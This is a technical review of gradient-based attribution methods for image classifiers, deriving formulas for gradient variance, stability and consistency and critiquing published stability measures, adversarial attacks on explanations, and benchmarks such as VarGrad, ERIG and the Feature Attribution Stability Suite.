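All directions are equally likely, so each entry of $v$ averages to zero, and so does the product of two different entries. The squares of the $n$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$.

In the variance of entry $i$, the constant $g_i$ drops out. What remains is the average square of the $i$-th entry of $rHv$:

$$\text{Variance}_i \approx \frac{r^2}{n}\sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

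Stability is the average cosine between $v$ and the sampled gradient. The length of that gradient is about $\lVert g\rVert + r\,u^{\top}Hv$, because to first order only a change along $g$ alters the length. Dividing by it and dropping terms in $r^2$ gives a cosine of

$$v\cdot u + \frac{r}{\lVert g\rVert}\left[v^{\top}Hv - (v\cdot u)(u^{\top}Hv)\right]$$

The term $v\cdot u$ averages to zero. The average of the rest is

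$$\text{Stability} \approx \frac{r\,(\operatorname{tr}H - u^{\top}Hu)}{n\lVert g\rVert}$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}H$, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For consistency, only the part of $rHv$ perpendicular to $g$ matters, because the part along $g$ changes the gradient's length and not its direction. Turning a vector by a small angle $\theta$ lowers its cosine with the original by $\theta^2/2$, and here $\theta$ is the length of the perpendicular part divided by $\lVert g\rVert$. Averaging over directions gives

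$$\text{Consistency} \approx 1 - \frac{r^2\left(\lVert H\rVert^2 - \lVert Hu\rVert^2\right)}{2n\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

with $\lVert H\rVert^2$ the sum of the squares of all entries of $H$ (the squared Frobenius norm). These formulas are for points on a sphere. For a ball in as many dimensions as an image has, they hardly change, since nearly all of the volume lies next to the surface.

The earlier worked example, $F = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at (1, 0), makes a quick check possible. Its Hessian has one nonzero entry, $H_{11} = 2$, so $u^{\top}Hu$ is 0.615 and $\lVert Hu\rVert^2$ is 1.23. With $r = 0.5$, $n = 2$ and $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 13$, the formulas come close to the averages over the four sampled points:

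| Statistic | Formula | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Stability | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Consistency | 0.987 | 0.986 |

The variance agrees exactly because $F$ is quadratic, so its gradient changes at a constant rate.

### What follows from the formulas

A variance map shows where a feature's effect is nonlinear or depends on other features, not how large the effect is, because the gradient does not appear in the formula for the variance. For example, $F = 10x_1 + x_2x_3$ has gradient (10, 1, 1) at the point (1, 1, 1), but its variance there is $(0, r^2/3, r^2/3)$. The most influential feature, $x_1$, has zero variance at every radius $r$ because its effect is linear and does not depend on the other features. The variance of $x_2$ and $x_3$ comes entirely from their interaction, since $H_{22}$ and $H_{33}$ are zero.

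Stability reflects how strongly the contour through $x_0$, the set of points where $F$ has the same value as at $x_0$, curves. The quantity $(\operatorname{tr}H - u^{\top}Hu)/\lVert g\rVert$ measures this curvature. In two dimensions it is 1 divided by the contour's radius, so an input on a circular contour of radius 10, sampled at $r = 1$, has a stability of 0.05. Contour curvature isn't much use for finding local optima, which is what Payne and colleagues want stability to do. The score moves towards the +1 seen at a minimum or the −1 seen at a maximum only when the gradient is so small that $rHv$ dominates it and the formula breaks down. Upward and downward bends also cancel in the trace, but not in the variance, where they are squared.

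At small radii, consistency is largely a rescaled variance. It is about 1 minus $v/(2\lVert g\rVert^2)$, where $v$ is the variance summed over all entries, excluding the part along $g$. In the example, the total variance is 0.5, of which 0.154 lies along the gradient. This leaves $v = 0.346$, so consistency is $0.346/26 = 0.013$ below 1.

The derivation assumes uniformly distributed directions. Payne and colleagues instead sample only towards reference photographs, so the average of $v$ is not zero and stability has a leading term $u\cdot\mathbb{E}[v]$, which is unrelated to curvature and does not shrink with the radius. Variance is less affected because it still depends only on changes in the gradient, although it gives extra weight to the directions in which photographs tend to differ.

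### Networks made of flat pieces

Many image classifiers, the ResNets in these experiments among them, use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes its class scores by a piecewise linear function. The input space splits into a huge number of regions, and within each region the gradient is constant. The Hessian of a class score is thus zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries. (Converting scores into probabilities adds some curvature, but only from that last step.)

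Taken literally, the formulas then give a variance of 0, a stability of 0 and a consistency of 1 at almost every input. These values are correct as long as all the sampled points lie in the same region as the input, but the gradient jumps at the boundary between regions. For example, $F = \max(0, x)$ has gradient 1 at $x = 0.1$. Samples at a distance of 0.05 on either side also have gradient 1, so the variance is 0. Samples at a distance of 0.5 have gradients 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25. The second derivative at 0.1 is zero whatever the sampling distance, so it can't be used to predict this difference.

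Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, also rely on a Taylor expansion, and they acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable. They appeal to theorems on how closely networks and smooth functions can approximate each other. These theorems are not enough to justify the expansion, because two functions can be close in value while their gradients are far apart. A sawtooth with teeth 0.001 high and slopes of ±1 stays within 0.001 of a flat line, whose gradient is zero everywhere.

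A better fix is to use the curvature of the blurred network. If the samples come from Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages, implies that the variance of entry $i$ of the gradient is at least $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squares in row $i$ of the blurred network's Hessian. This holds even when the network itself has kinks. At the kink of $\max(0, x)$, the bound is 0.16 and the true variance is 0.25. For ReLU networks, then, "curvature" must mean curvature at the scale of the sampling. A variance reported without a radius or noise level therefore means very little.

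### Shattered gradients

Networks differ in how often their gradients jump and in whether those jumps are related. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* describes "shattered gradients" as gradients that fluctuate rapidly and noisily as the input changes. The term comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who found in 2017 that in plain deep networks the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. Skip connections, the shortcuts between layers that define a ResNet, make the correlation fall much more slowly.

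Shattering changes how the variance grows with the radius. In a smooth model, the variance grows with $r^2$. In a ReLU network, the number of boundaries between the input and a sampled point grows roughly in proportion to $r$. If the jumps in the gradient at these boundaries are unrelated, the squared change in the gradient grows with the number of jumps, so the variance is proportional to $r$. Once the radius exceeds the distance over which gradients resemble one another, the variance stops growing, because the gradients are already random and more jumps do not make them more so. Plotting variance against radius would show which of these applies. Payne and colleagues show maps at three radii, but they rescaled the values for display, so the maps cannot be used for this.

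Consistency is still informative here. If each gradient is a common signal plus unrelated noise of the same length, two such gradients have a cosine of about 0.5 in high dimensions, so consistency estimates the fraction of the squared gradient length that nearby points share. Stability under uniform sampling is close to zero.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* derives a formula for how gradient noise affects the variance of attributions that average gradients along a path. If the noise at different points is uncorrelated, the variance is proportional to the integral of the squared weights given to those points. The paper uses this to argue that its weights reduce variance relative to standard integrated gradients, whose weight is 1 everywhere. But among all weightings with a total of 1, equal weights have the smallest integral of squares, so any weighting with less variance must have a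 smaller total, which shrinks the signal along with the noise. For example, weights that rise evenly from 0 to 1 cut the variance to a third and the total to a half. After rescaling to a total of 1, their variance is a third higher than that of equal weights.

The white-noise assumption is also too strong taken literally, since two points within one linear region have identical gradients.

### Spread is not error

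Gradient variance is easy to confuse with the uncertainty of an averaged gradient. Variance describes the model around an input, and drawing more samples only estimates it better. The uncertainty of the average describes the calculation, and it vanishes with enough samples. For $N$ independent draws:

$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\text{gradient variance}}{N}$$

Suppose the gradient for a pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4 over the noisy copies. Its standard deviation is then 2, four times the mean. The standard error of the average falls from 0.2 with 100 copies to 0.089 with 500 and 0.02 with 10,000, but the variance of the single gradients remains 4.

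Suppose another pixel has a mean of 0.3, the same variance and independent fluctuations. With 100 copies, the difference of 0.2 between the two averages has a standard error of 0.28, so the averages come out in the wrong order about one time in four. Reducing the standard error to half the difference takes 800 copies. An averaged explanation can therefore still be right when gradient variance is high, but it needs more copies.

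*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that smoothed gradients, such as SmoothGrad's, are unbiased estimates of the gradient of a blurred network and converge to it as the number of samples increases. The shape of the blur determines the limit, and how fast the average converges depends on the distribution of the samples.

A variance map also has sampling error. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $N$ samples is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, which is 32% for 20 samples, 20% for 50 and 6% for 500. Occasional extreme gradients increase this error.

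### VarGrad and the missing gradient

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines VarGrad for any explanation method. When the explanation is the plain gradient, VarGrad is the variance of the gradient under Gaussian noise. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ input values moves the input a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so $\sigma = 0.025$ moves an image with 150,528 values by about 10.

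Seo and colleagues expanded this case in a Taylor series and concluded that VarGrad is "independent of the gradient" and contains only higher derivatives of the class score. Their leading term is $\sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, the formula derived above with $\sigma^2$ in place of $r^2/n$. Sarpong and Commey say more simply that VarGrad highlights features whose gradient is locally unstable. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, but VarGrad does not, although Sarpong and Commey describe both that way. For example, a linear model with weights (3, −0.5) has the gradient (3, −0.5) after any amount of smoothing, but its VarGrad explanation is (0, 0).

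VarGrad is independent of the gradient in the sense that adding a linear function to the model changes the gradient but not VarGrad. The two maps can still look alike in practice. In logistic regression, for example, the output is a curved function of a single weighted sum of the features, so the gradient of feature $i$ is its weight $w_i$ times a factor common to all features. The variance is then $w_i^2$ times the variance of that factor, and VarGrad ranks the features exactly as the absolute gradient does. In deep networks, too, large weights produce both large gradients and large jumps in the gradient. This probably explains why variance maps show recognisable objects even though the gradient itself does not appear in the formula.

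Seo and colleagues misread their own result when they also conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient smooth". They found that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and they looked for a separate smoothing term but found none. The whole sum is, term by term, the expansion of a Gaussian blur of the gradient.

### What smoothing removes and variance keeps

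*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses explanations by treating a network's output as a sum of slow and fast waves in the input values. "Fast" refers to how quickly the output changes as a pixel's value changes, not to fine detail in the picture. Differentiating multiplies each wave by its frequency, so small, fast ripples dominate the plain gradient. Averaging over noise damps fast waves more than slow ones. Together, the two operations let through a middle band of frequencies whose position is set by the noise level.

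The function $f(x) = \sin x + 0.1\sin 10x$ illustrates the effect. The ripple, $0.1\sin 10x$, has a tenth of the amplitude of the slow wave, $\sin x$, but their gradients have the same amplitude. With noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, SmoothGrad keeps 96% of the slow wave's gradient and only 1% of the ripple's. Yet the ripple supplies 92% of the variance that VarGrad measures, averaged over $x$.

Mehrpanah and colleagues focus on averages of squared gradients (SmoothGrad-Squared), and prove that changing only the noise level can produce contradictory explanations of which pixels matter. Their formula for this case also damps fast waves, which cannot be right in general, because squares are never negative and so don't cancel. In the example, the noise spreads the squared ripple over the neighbourhood without removing it. The ripple's mean squared gradient is almost exactly 0.5 at every $x$, but their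 formula would shrink it by a factor of about 65 million.

SmoothGrad-Squared matters here because of a simple identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla F)^2\right] = \text{VarGrad} + \text{SmoothGrad}^2$$

For the pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4, the mean square is 4.25, and variance makes up 94% of it. So when gradients are very noisy, evidence for squared gradients is largely evidence for VarGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested squared gradients by deletion, which works like pixel flipping, so a lower score is better. On ImageNet, squaring improved SmoothGrad from 0.179 to 0.157 and integrated gradients from 0.182 to 0.168. Their remedies for the dependence on noise did less well, with 0.187 for choosing the noise level separately for each image and 0.169 for averaging over many levels.

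### VarGrad against SmoothGrad

*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) compared the two methods on everyday objects (ImageNet-S), skin lesions (ISIC) and scenes (Places365), using 20 noisy copies per image. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds the most important pixels first, and a higher score is better. The paper's own metric, RCAP, restores the top-ranked pixels on a blank image and multiplies the model's confidence by those pixels' share of the map's total.

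| Dataset | Method | RCAP (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | SmoothGrad | 0.107 | 0.605 | 0.078 |
| | VarGrad | 0.381 | 0.681 | 0.104 |
| ISIC | SmoothGrad | 0.364 | 0.744 | 0.490 |
| | VarGrad | 0.508 | 0.753 | 0.464 |
| Places365 | SmoothGrad | 0.048 | 0.474 | 0.148 |
| | VarGrad | 0.123 | 0.495 | 0.184 |

VarGrad wins every comparison on RCAP and insertion but loses on deletion for two of the three datasets. Part of its large RCAP margin arises because variance is in squared units, and squaring a map concentrates it without changing the order of the pixels. With attributions of 3, 2 and 1, the top pixel holds 50% of the total before squaring and 64% after. Insertion and deletion use only the order, so their mixed results are a fairer comparison. Taking the square root of the VarGrad map before computing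 RCAP would show how much of the lead remains without the squaring.

Huang and Liu use variance as a filter. Their method averages absolute gradients, then multiplies them by the variance everywhere except at the pixels with the highest variance, which it leaves unchanged. Compared with no filter, leaving only the top 15% of pixels unchanged raised RCAP on ImageNet-S from 0.309 to 0.438. Deletion improved only from 0.108 to 0.104, and insertion worsened from 0.684 to 0.682. The filter darkened the background but barely changed the ranking of pixels. Huang and Liu reason that gradients vary more for more important features, but this fails for any feature with a large linear effect.

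The broader benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable to SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Adding them to five attribution methods, including integrated and expected gradients, did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. Mean faithfulness scores rose for some methods and fell for others, but by less than 0.08, while the metrics averaged into each score typically differed from one another by more than 0.2. The one clear benefit was that SmoothGrad produced more localised maps. Klein and colleagues present the lack of improvement as contradicting an earlier benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, in which such additions helped. Since they took the variance of other attributions and not of plain gradients, their result doesn't rule out that VarGrad improves on a plain saliency map. It clearly does in Huang and Liu's ImageNet-S test,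 where VarGrad has an insertion score of 0.681 and the plain saliency map 0.451.

### Variance over the course of training

Variance of Gradients (VoG) is a different statistic with a similar name. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker introduced it in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) to rank training and test images by how hard they are for a model. They save the network at several checkpoints during training and, for one unchanged image, compute the input gradient of its class score at each checkpoint. They then measure how much each pixel's gradient varies between checkpoints, average over the pixels and normalise within the class, which gives one number per image rather than a map.

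They report that high-scoring images are harder to learn and include a disproportionate share of corrupted or memorised examples, and that models make fewer errors on the lowest-scoring images. Someone checking a dataset could therefore start with the highest-scoring images.

VoG keeps the input fixed while the parameters change, so the relevant second derivatives are the mixed ones, which describe how the input gradient changes with the weights. This makes VoG very different from gradient variance. For a linear model, the gradient variance around any input is zero, but VoG is positive whenever training changes the weights. That VoG would still be useless for ranking images, because the input gradient of a linear model is made up of its weights and is the same for every image of a class.

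## How much does an explanation change when the input changes slightly?

Gradient variance and gradient-direction consistency are averages over the neighbourhood of an input. Perturbation stability is measured more directly, by changing an input slightly, recomputing the explanation and measuring the distance between the two explanations. Researchers disagree about what to divide that distance by and whether to measure the typical or the largest change, and either choice can reverse a ranking of methods.

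### The main measures

Let $e(x)$ be the explanation of an input $x$, with one attribution per feature, and let $x'$ be a slightly perturbed copy of $x$. Yeh and colleagues (2019) measure the plain distance between the two explanations. Maximum sensitivity is the largest such distance in a small neighbourhood, and average sensitivity is the mean:

$$\text{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{x'} \lVert e(x') - e(x)\rVert \qquad \text{AvgSens}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\lVert e(x') - e(x)\rVert$$

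Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) divide by the distance between the inputs, so that a large change counts for less if the perturbation was large too. The result is the local Lipschitz estimate, named after the constant that limits how fast a function can change:

$$\text{Lip}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x') - e(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

All three depend on units. Doubling every attribution doubles the score, although the heatmap looks the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

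$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x') - e(x)}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x' - x}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The fractions inside the norms are computed entry by entry, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. Relative representation stability has the same numerator, but its denominator is the percentage change in a hidden layer's activations. Relative output stability divides by the change in the class scores, measured as a distance rather than a percentage. All three use only perturbed inputs that keep the predicted class. Despite the names, a higher value on any of these measures means a less stable explanation.

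Dividing entry by entry gives tiny attributions a lot of influence. If an explanation moves from (10, 0.01) to (10, 0.03), its second entry grows by 200%, so the numerator is 2, even though the whole vector moves by only 0.2% of its length. An attribution of exactly zero makes the numerator infinite unless the software adds a small constant. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses the name "relative input stability" for a version that divides the length of the change by the length of the whole vector. That version avoids the problem, but its scores can't be compared with those of Agarwal and colleagues.

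### One explanation, three verdicts

The model $f(x) = x^3$ has a single input, and its plain-gradient explanation is $3x^2$. Suppose we add 0.1 to the input, once at $x = 1$ and once at $x = 10$. (The measures take a maximum over many perturbations, but one is enough to see the effect.)

At $x = 1$, the explanation rises from 3 to 3.63, so the local Lipschitz ratio is 0.63/0.1 = 6.3. The relative output stability score is 0.21/0.331 = 0.63, because the explanation changes by 21% and the output rises from 1 to 1.331. The table's values for $x = 10$ are calculated the same way.

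| Measure | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the explanation | 0.63 | 6.03 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 6.3 | 60.3 |
| Relative input stability | 2.1 | 2.01 |
| Relative output stability | 0.63 | 0.00066 |

Three stability measures, all calculated correctly, give different results for the same two explanations. The explanation at $x = 10$ is almost ten times less stable than the one at $x = 1$ by the Lipschitz ratio, and about equally stable by relative input stability. It is about 950 times more stable by relative output stability, because the output changes so much at $x = 10$.

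Relative output stability has its own units problem. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 doesn't change its predicted classes or the percentage changes in its gradients, but it makes the denominator ten times larger and so reduces the measured instability to a tenth.

### When the explanation should change

The choice of denominator matters because an explanation is supposed to describe what the model does. If the model treats two similar inputs differently, a good explanation will differ too, and a measure should not penalise that difference. Agarwal and colleagues object to the Lipschitz estimate on these grounds, because it implicitly assumes that the model behaves similarly on similar inputs.

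In one example, a small network was trained to separate two rings of points. It assigned a test point and all its perturbed copies to the same class, but the hidden activations for some copies were far from the original's and resembled those of the other class. Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in activations is meant to allow for such cases.

We can check how well this works on $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The model has switched from one feature to the other, so the explanation should change completely, yet the Lipschitz ratio is 100. Relative output stability does even worse, because the output has not changed and only $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the score finite.

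For relative representation stability, the result depends on the details. Two ReLU units can compute this function for positive inputs, one holding $x_1 - x_2$ when that is positive and the other holding $x_2$. Between the two points, the first unit falls from 0.01 to 0. Entry by entry, that is a change of 100%, which largely offsets the change in the explanation. Measured on the whole hidden vector, it is a change of 1.4%, which offsets almost nothing. (The entry-by-entry version runs into another obstacle here, because it has to divide by the zero in the original explanation.)

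The relative measures therefore only partly address the objection. They adjust for how much the model changed but do not show whether the explanation changed in the right way. An explanation that moves to the wrong feature gets the same adjustment as one that moves to the right feature. The measures also require choosing a hidden layer and having access to its activations.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including a random control, on three tabular datasets about credit risk, bail decisions and income. They perturbed 100 test points from each dataset 50 times each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on relative representation and output stability, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. Scores for relative input stability were lower than for the other two measures, but the difference means little because the three denominators are in different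 units.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Fifty random perturbations may all miss one that drastically changes the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that a deliberate search can find such a perturbation for gradient-based explanations, one too small to see that leaves the prediction the same. Dombrowski and colleagues published similar attacks that year and attributed the vulnerability to geometry. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that an attacker can produce an arbitrary attribution map with a negligible change in the prediction.

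The geometry is the curvature from the small-radius formulas. A step of length $r$ in direction $v$ changes the output by about $r\,g\cdot v$ and the gradient by about $rHv$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. An attacker wants to change the gradient a lot and the output very little. Keeping the output constant rules out only the direction of $g$. For an image with 150,528 values, that leaves 150,527 dimensions in which the attacker can pick the direction with the most curvature. In effect, the attack moves the input along a contour of the model. For example, moving a distance of 1 along a circular contour of radius 10 turns the gradient by about 6° without changing the output.

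If the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, a random step changes the gradient far less than a worst-case step of the same length. Suppose only one direction is curved, with curvature $\lambda$. A step of length $r$ along it changes the gradient by $r\lambda$. A random step of the same length typically has only 1/388 of its length in that direction, because the input has 150,528 dimensions and 388 is the square root of that number. The best of 50 random steps reaches about 2.5/388, which is still about 155 times smaller than the worst case, and the best of 5,000 reaches only about 3.8/388. If the curvature were the same in all directions, random and worst-case steps would change the gradient by the same amount.

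This also limits what gradient-direction consistency can guarantee. If the curved direction is perpendicular to the gradient and a step of length $r$ along it turns the gradient by 45°, the consistency formula gives about 0.999997 at the same radius. An attacker can therefore easily redirect some explanations whose average consistency is almost perfect.

The attack in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* searches for a perturbation that changes the explanation but not the predicted class. It starts from a random perturbation and computes the cosine between the original and the perturbed explanation. It differentiates that cosine with respect to the input, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the cosine, and brings the result back into the permitted range. It applies a penalty if the predicted class is about to change. After 100 steps,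 it shrinks any perturbation that still changes the class until the class stays the same. The procedure runs three times per image from different starting points.

Differentiating a gradient-based explanation requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network. The attack therefore replaces the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while searching for a perturbation, an idea taken from Dombrowski and colleagues, and then evaluates the perturbation on the original network.

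### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

The method that this attack was built to test, ERIG for short, tries to make integrated gradients less jumpy. It moves from the baseline to the input in 200 steps and divides the change in output at each step among the features. Feature $i$ receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient at that step and the "temperature" $\tau$ is a constant, usually 3. With two features and gradients of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.935 and 0.065. With gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 they are 0.507 and 0.493, so the method practically ignores differences between small gradients. An older method, IDGI, makes the shares proportional to $g_i^2$ and gives 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases.

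A theorem splits the change in an ERIG explanation into two parts. One comes from the change in the model's output along the path, which a faithful explanation should reflect. The other comes from changes in the shares, and its upper bound is proportional to $1/\tau$. This is a sensible way to separate legitimate change from noise, but a high temperature $\tau$ also removes useful information, because the shares become equal as $\tau$ grows and the explanation stops distinguishing between features. The right value of $\tau$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them by 10 multiplies every $g_i^2$ by 100.

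The experiments used 100 ImageNet images and six networks, with changes of up to 0.1 in every input value. For random noise, the scores are the worst of 50 draws. The main result is that ERIG improves on integrated gradients by up to four orders of magnitude. On ResNet101, maximum sensitivity falls from 0.687 with integrated gradients to 0.000086 with ERIG, a factor of about 8,000. But relative input stability, in the whole-vector version, falls only from 30.3 to 1.07, a factor of 28. The two results are consistent if the maps from integrated gradients have a norm about 280 times larger than ERIG's. Most of the drop in maximum sensitivity would then come from ERIG's attributions being smaller.

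The same correction shrinks the lead over the next-best method. The paper reports it as about 55-fold, averaged over three measures and six networks. On relative input stability alone, the lead averages about 7-fold, ranging from 1.4 on ViT-Base to 13 on DeiT3. The rankings of the older methods also change. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad is five times more stable than integrated gradients by maximum sensitivity (0.139 against 0.687) but more than three times less stable by the relative measure (102 against 30.3). The latter result seems to conflict with SmoothGrad's first place in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, though the data and the formulas differ.

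The attack was run on the three methods that one can differentiate with a reasonable amount of computation. The table gives relative input stability, where lower is better.

| Network | Integrated gradients: random | Integrated gradients: attack | IDGI: random | IDGI: attack | ERIG: random | ERIG: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
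| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 2.20 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 13.4 | 65.7 | 1.60 | 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 62.0 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

ERIG stays ahead in every comparison, but the paper's claim that this advantage carries over "unchanged" is too strong. On EfficientNet, the attack makes ERIG 11 times less stable and cuts its lead over integrated gradients from 15-fold to less than 5-fold.

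In three places the attack scores are lower than the random ones, most clearly for integrated gradients on EVA-02. A true worst case could never score lower than a random draw, so the attack columns are best read as lower bounds on how much an attacker could change the explanation. One likely reason for the low scores is that the attack maximises the angle between two maps, whereas the table measures the length of the change. The attack also rejects perturbations that change the predicted class, and the formula for the random test has no such condition.

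Under the maximum sensitivity measure, the attack changes integrated gradients only 1.8 to 3.7 times as much as random noise does, far below the factor of 155 in the extreme case. The large radius may be the reason. Random noise of this size moves a ResNet101 input by a distance of about 22, and if gradients are already unrelated at that distance, a step in almost any direction will change the explanation a lot. A test at a much smaller radius would probably show a wider gap between the attack and random noise.

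Much of ERIG's stability comes from squaring the gradients, which discards their signs. In an additional experiment that restored the signs, relative input stability under random noise rose from 1.07 to 41.6 on ResNet101, which is worse than integrated gradients. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV4 it rose to 16.0 and 21.2, only slightly better than integrated gradients. Nearly all of ERIG's relative advantage on these three networks therefore depends on dropping the sign, which can flip under a tiny perturbation when a gradient is close to zero. ERIG kept more of its advantage on the three transformer networks.

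Running these tests on 100 images, with 50 perturbations per image and 200 steps per explanation, takes a million passes through the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* suggests instead estimating the noise in a single map with methods from image processing. This estimate ranks the combinations of network and method in nearly the same order as maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. Its correlation with the relative measure is only 0.52 to 0.55, and about 0.2 without ERIG, so it seems to mainly reflect the scale of the attributions.

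### Rotation, brightness and compression

Many photographs are tilted, too bright or heavily compressed, while few are attacked. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared explanations before and after five such changes: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise and strong JPEG compression. They used about 70,000 images from three datasets and four network architectures. They scored only pairs of images with the same predicted class, because otherwise the two explanations would concern different predictions. Agarwal and colleagues had already built this condition into their formulas.

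The four explanation methods are integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME. GradientSHAP is closely related to integrated gradients and estimates Shapley values from sampled gradients. Both of these methods used an all-zero baseline. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late layer and enlarges the result into a coarse heatmap. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a linear model to the network's responses, without using gradients.

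Each pair of maps received three scores. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness, the Spearman correlation compares the order of all the values, and the Jaccard index compares the 100 highest values. The combined score is the mean of the three, after the correlation is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published table gives the rescaled correlations, which make maps look more similar than they are because unrelated maps would score 0.5. The correlations below are therefore converted back to the usual scale.

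| Method | Structural similarity, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Jaccard index, ImageNet | Combined, ImageNet | Combined, CIFAR-10 | Combined, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

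For integrated gradients, a correlation of 0.21 means the order of the pixels is mostly lost. A Jaccard index of 0.06 means only about 11 of the top 100 values are still in the top 100 after the input changes. Someone who uses the highlighted pixels to see what the network relied on would get a largely different answer from a slightly altered photograph.

Much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its low resolution. In the convolutional networks, its map has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a 20-pixel shift moves the image by less than one cell.

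Rotations and shifts gave a mean combined score of 0.497, against 0.557 for brightness and noise and 0.576 for JPEG compression (without LIME). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests with noise alone overestimate robustness. But their formulas compare the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating or shifting the second one back. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the highlighted area moves with it, the explanation is still correct but gets a lower score. The objection about justified change applies here too, and reversing the rotation or shift before comparing the maps would address it.

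Other parts of the benchmark need caution:

- The share of pairs that kept their predicted class does not add up. The highest shares listed for the five perturbations average 41%, yet the mean given for ImageNet is 63%.
- For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the networks received a new final layer for 80 classes but no fine-tuning on the dataset, so the predictions being explained there probably mean little.
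- The comparison of architectures is unusable for Grad-CAM. The lowest ImageNet score given for any architecture is 0.790, but the average over all four is 0.722.

The order of the methods is the same on all three datasets and is probably sound. The finer comparisons are not.

### Typical drift instead of the worst case

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, are interested in ordinary operation and not in attacks. Their Explanation Reliability Index averages over mild changes:

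$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(e(x), e(\text{changed } x)\big)\right]$$

Here $d$ is any distance between explanations, and $\Delta$ is called the drift. An index of 1 means no drift. When the change is Gaussian noise and $d$ is the usual distance, $\Delta$ is average sensitivity. Other versions of the index measure drift after adding a redundant copy of a feature, between neighbouring moments in a time series, or between successive versions of a model.

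The experiments covered brain-wave recordings (EEG), activity data from wearable sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10, with 10 random seeds and 500 samples each. Under noise, integrated gradients drifted by about 0.997 on each of the first three datasets, which gives an index of 0.50. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, drifted by between 0.76 and 0.98, and random attributions by between 6.4 and 32.6. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients had an index of 0.992.

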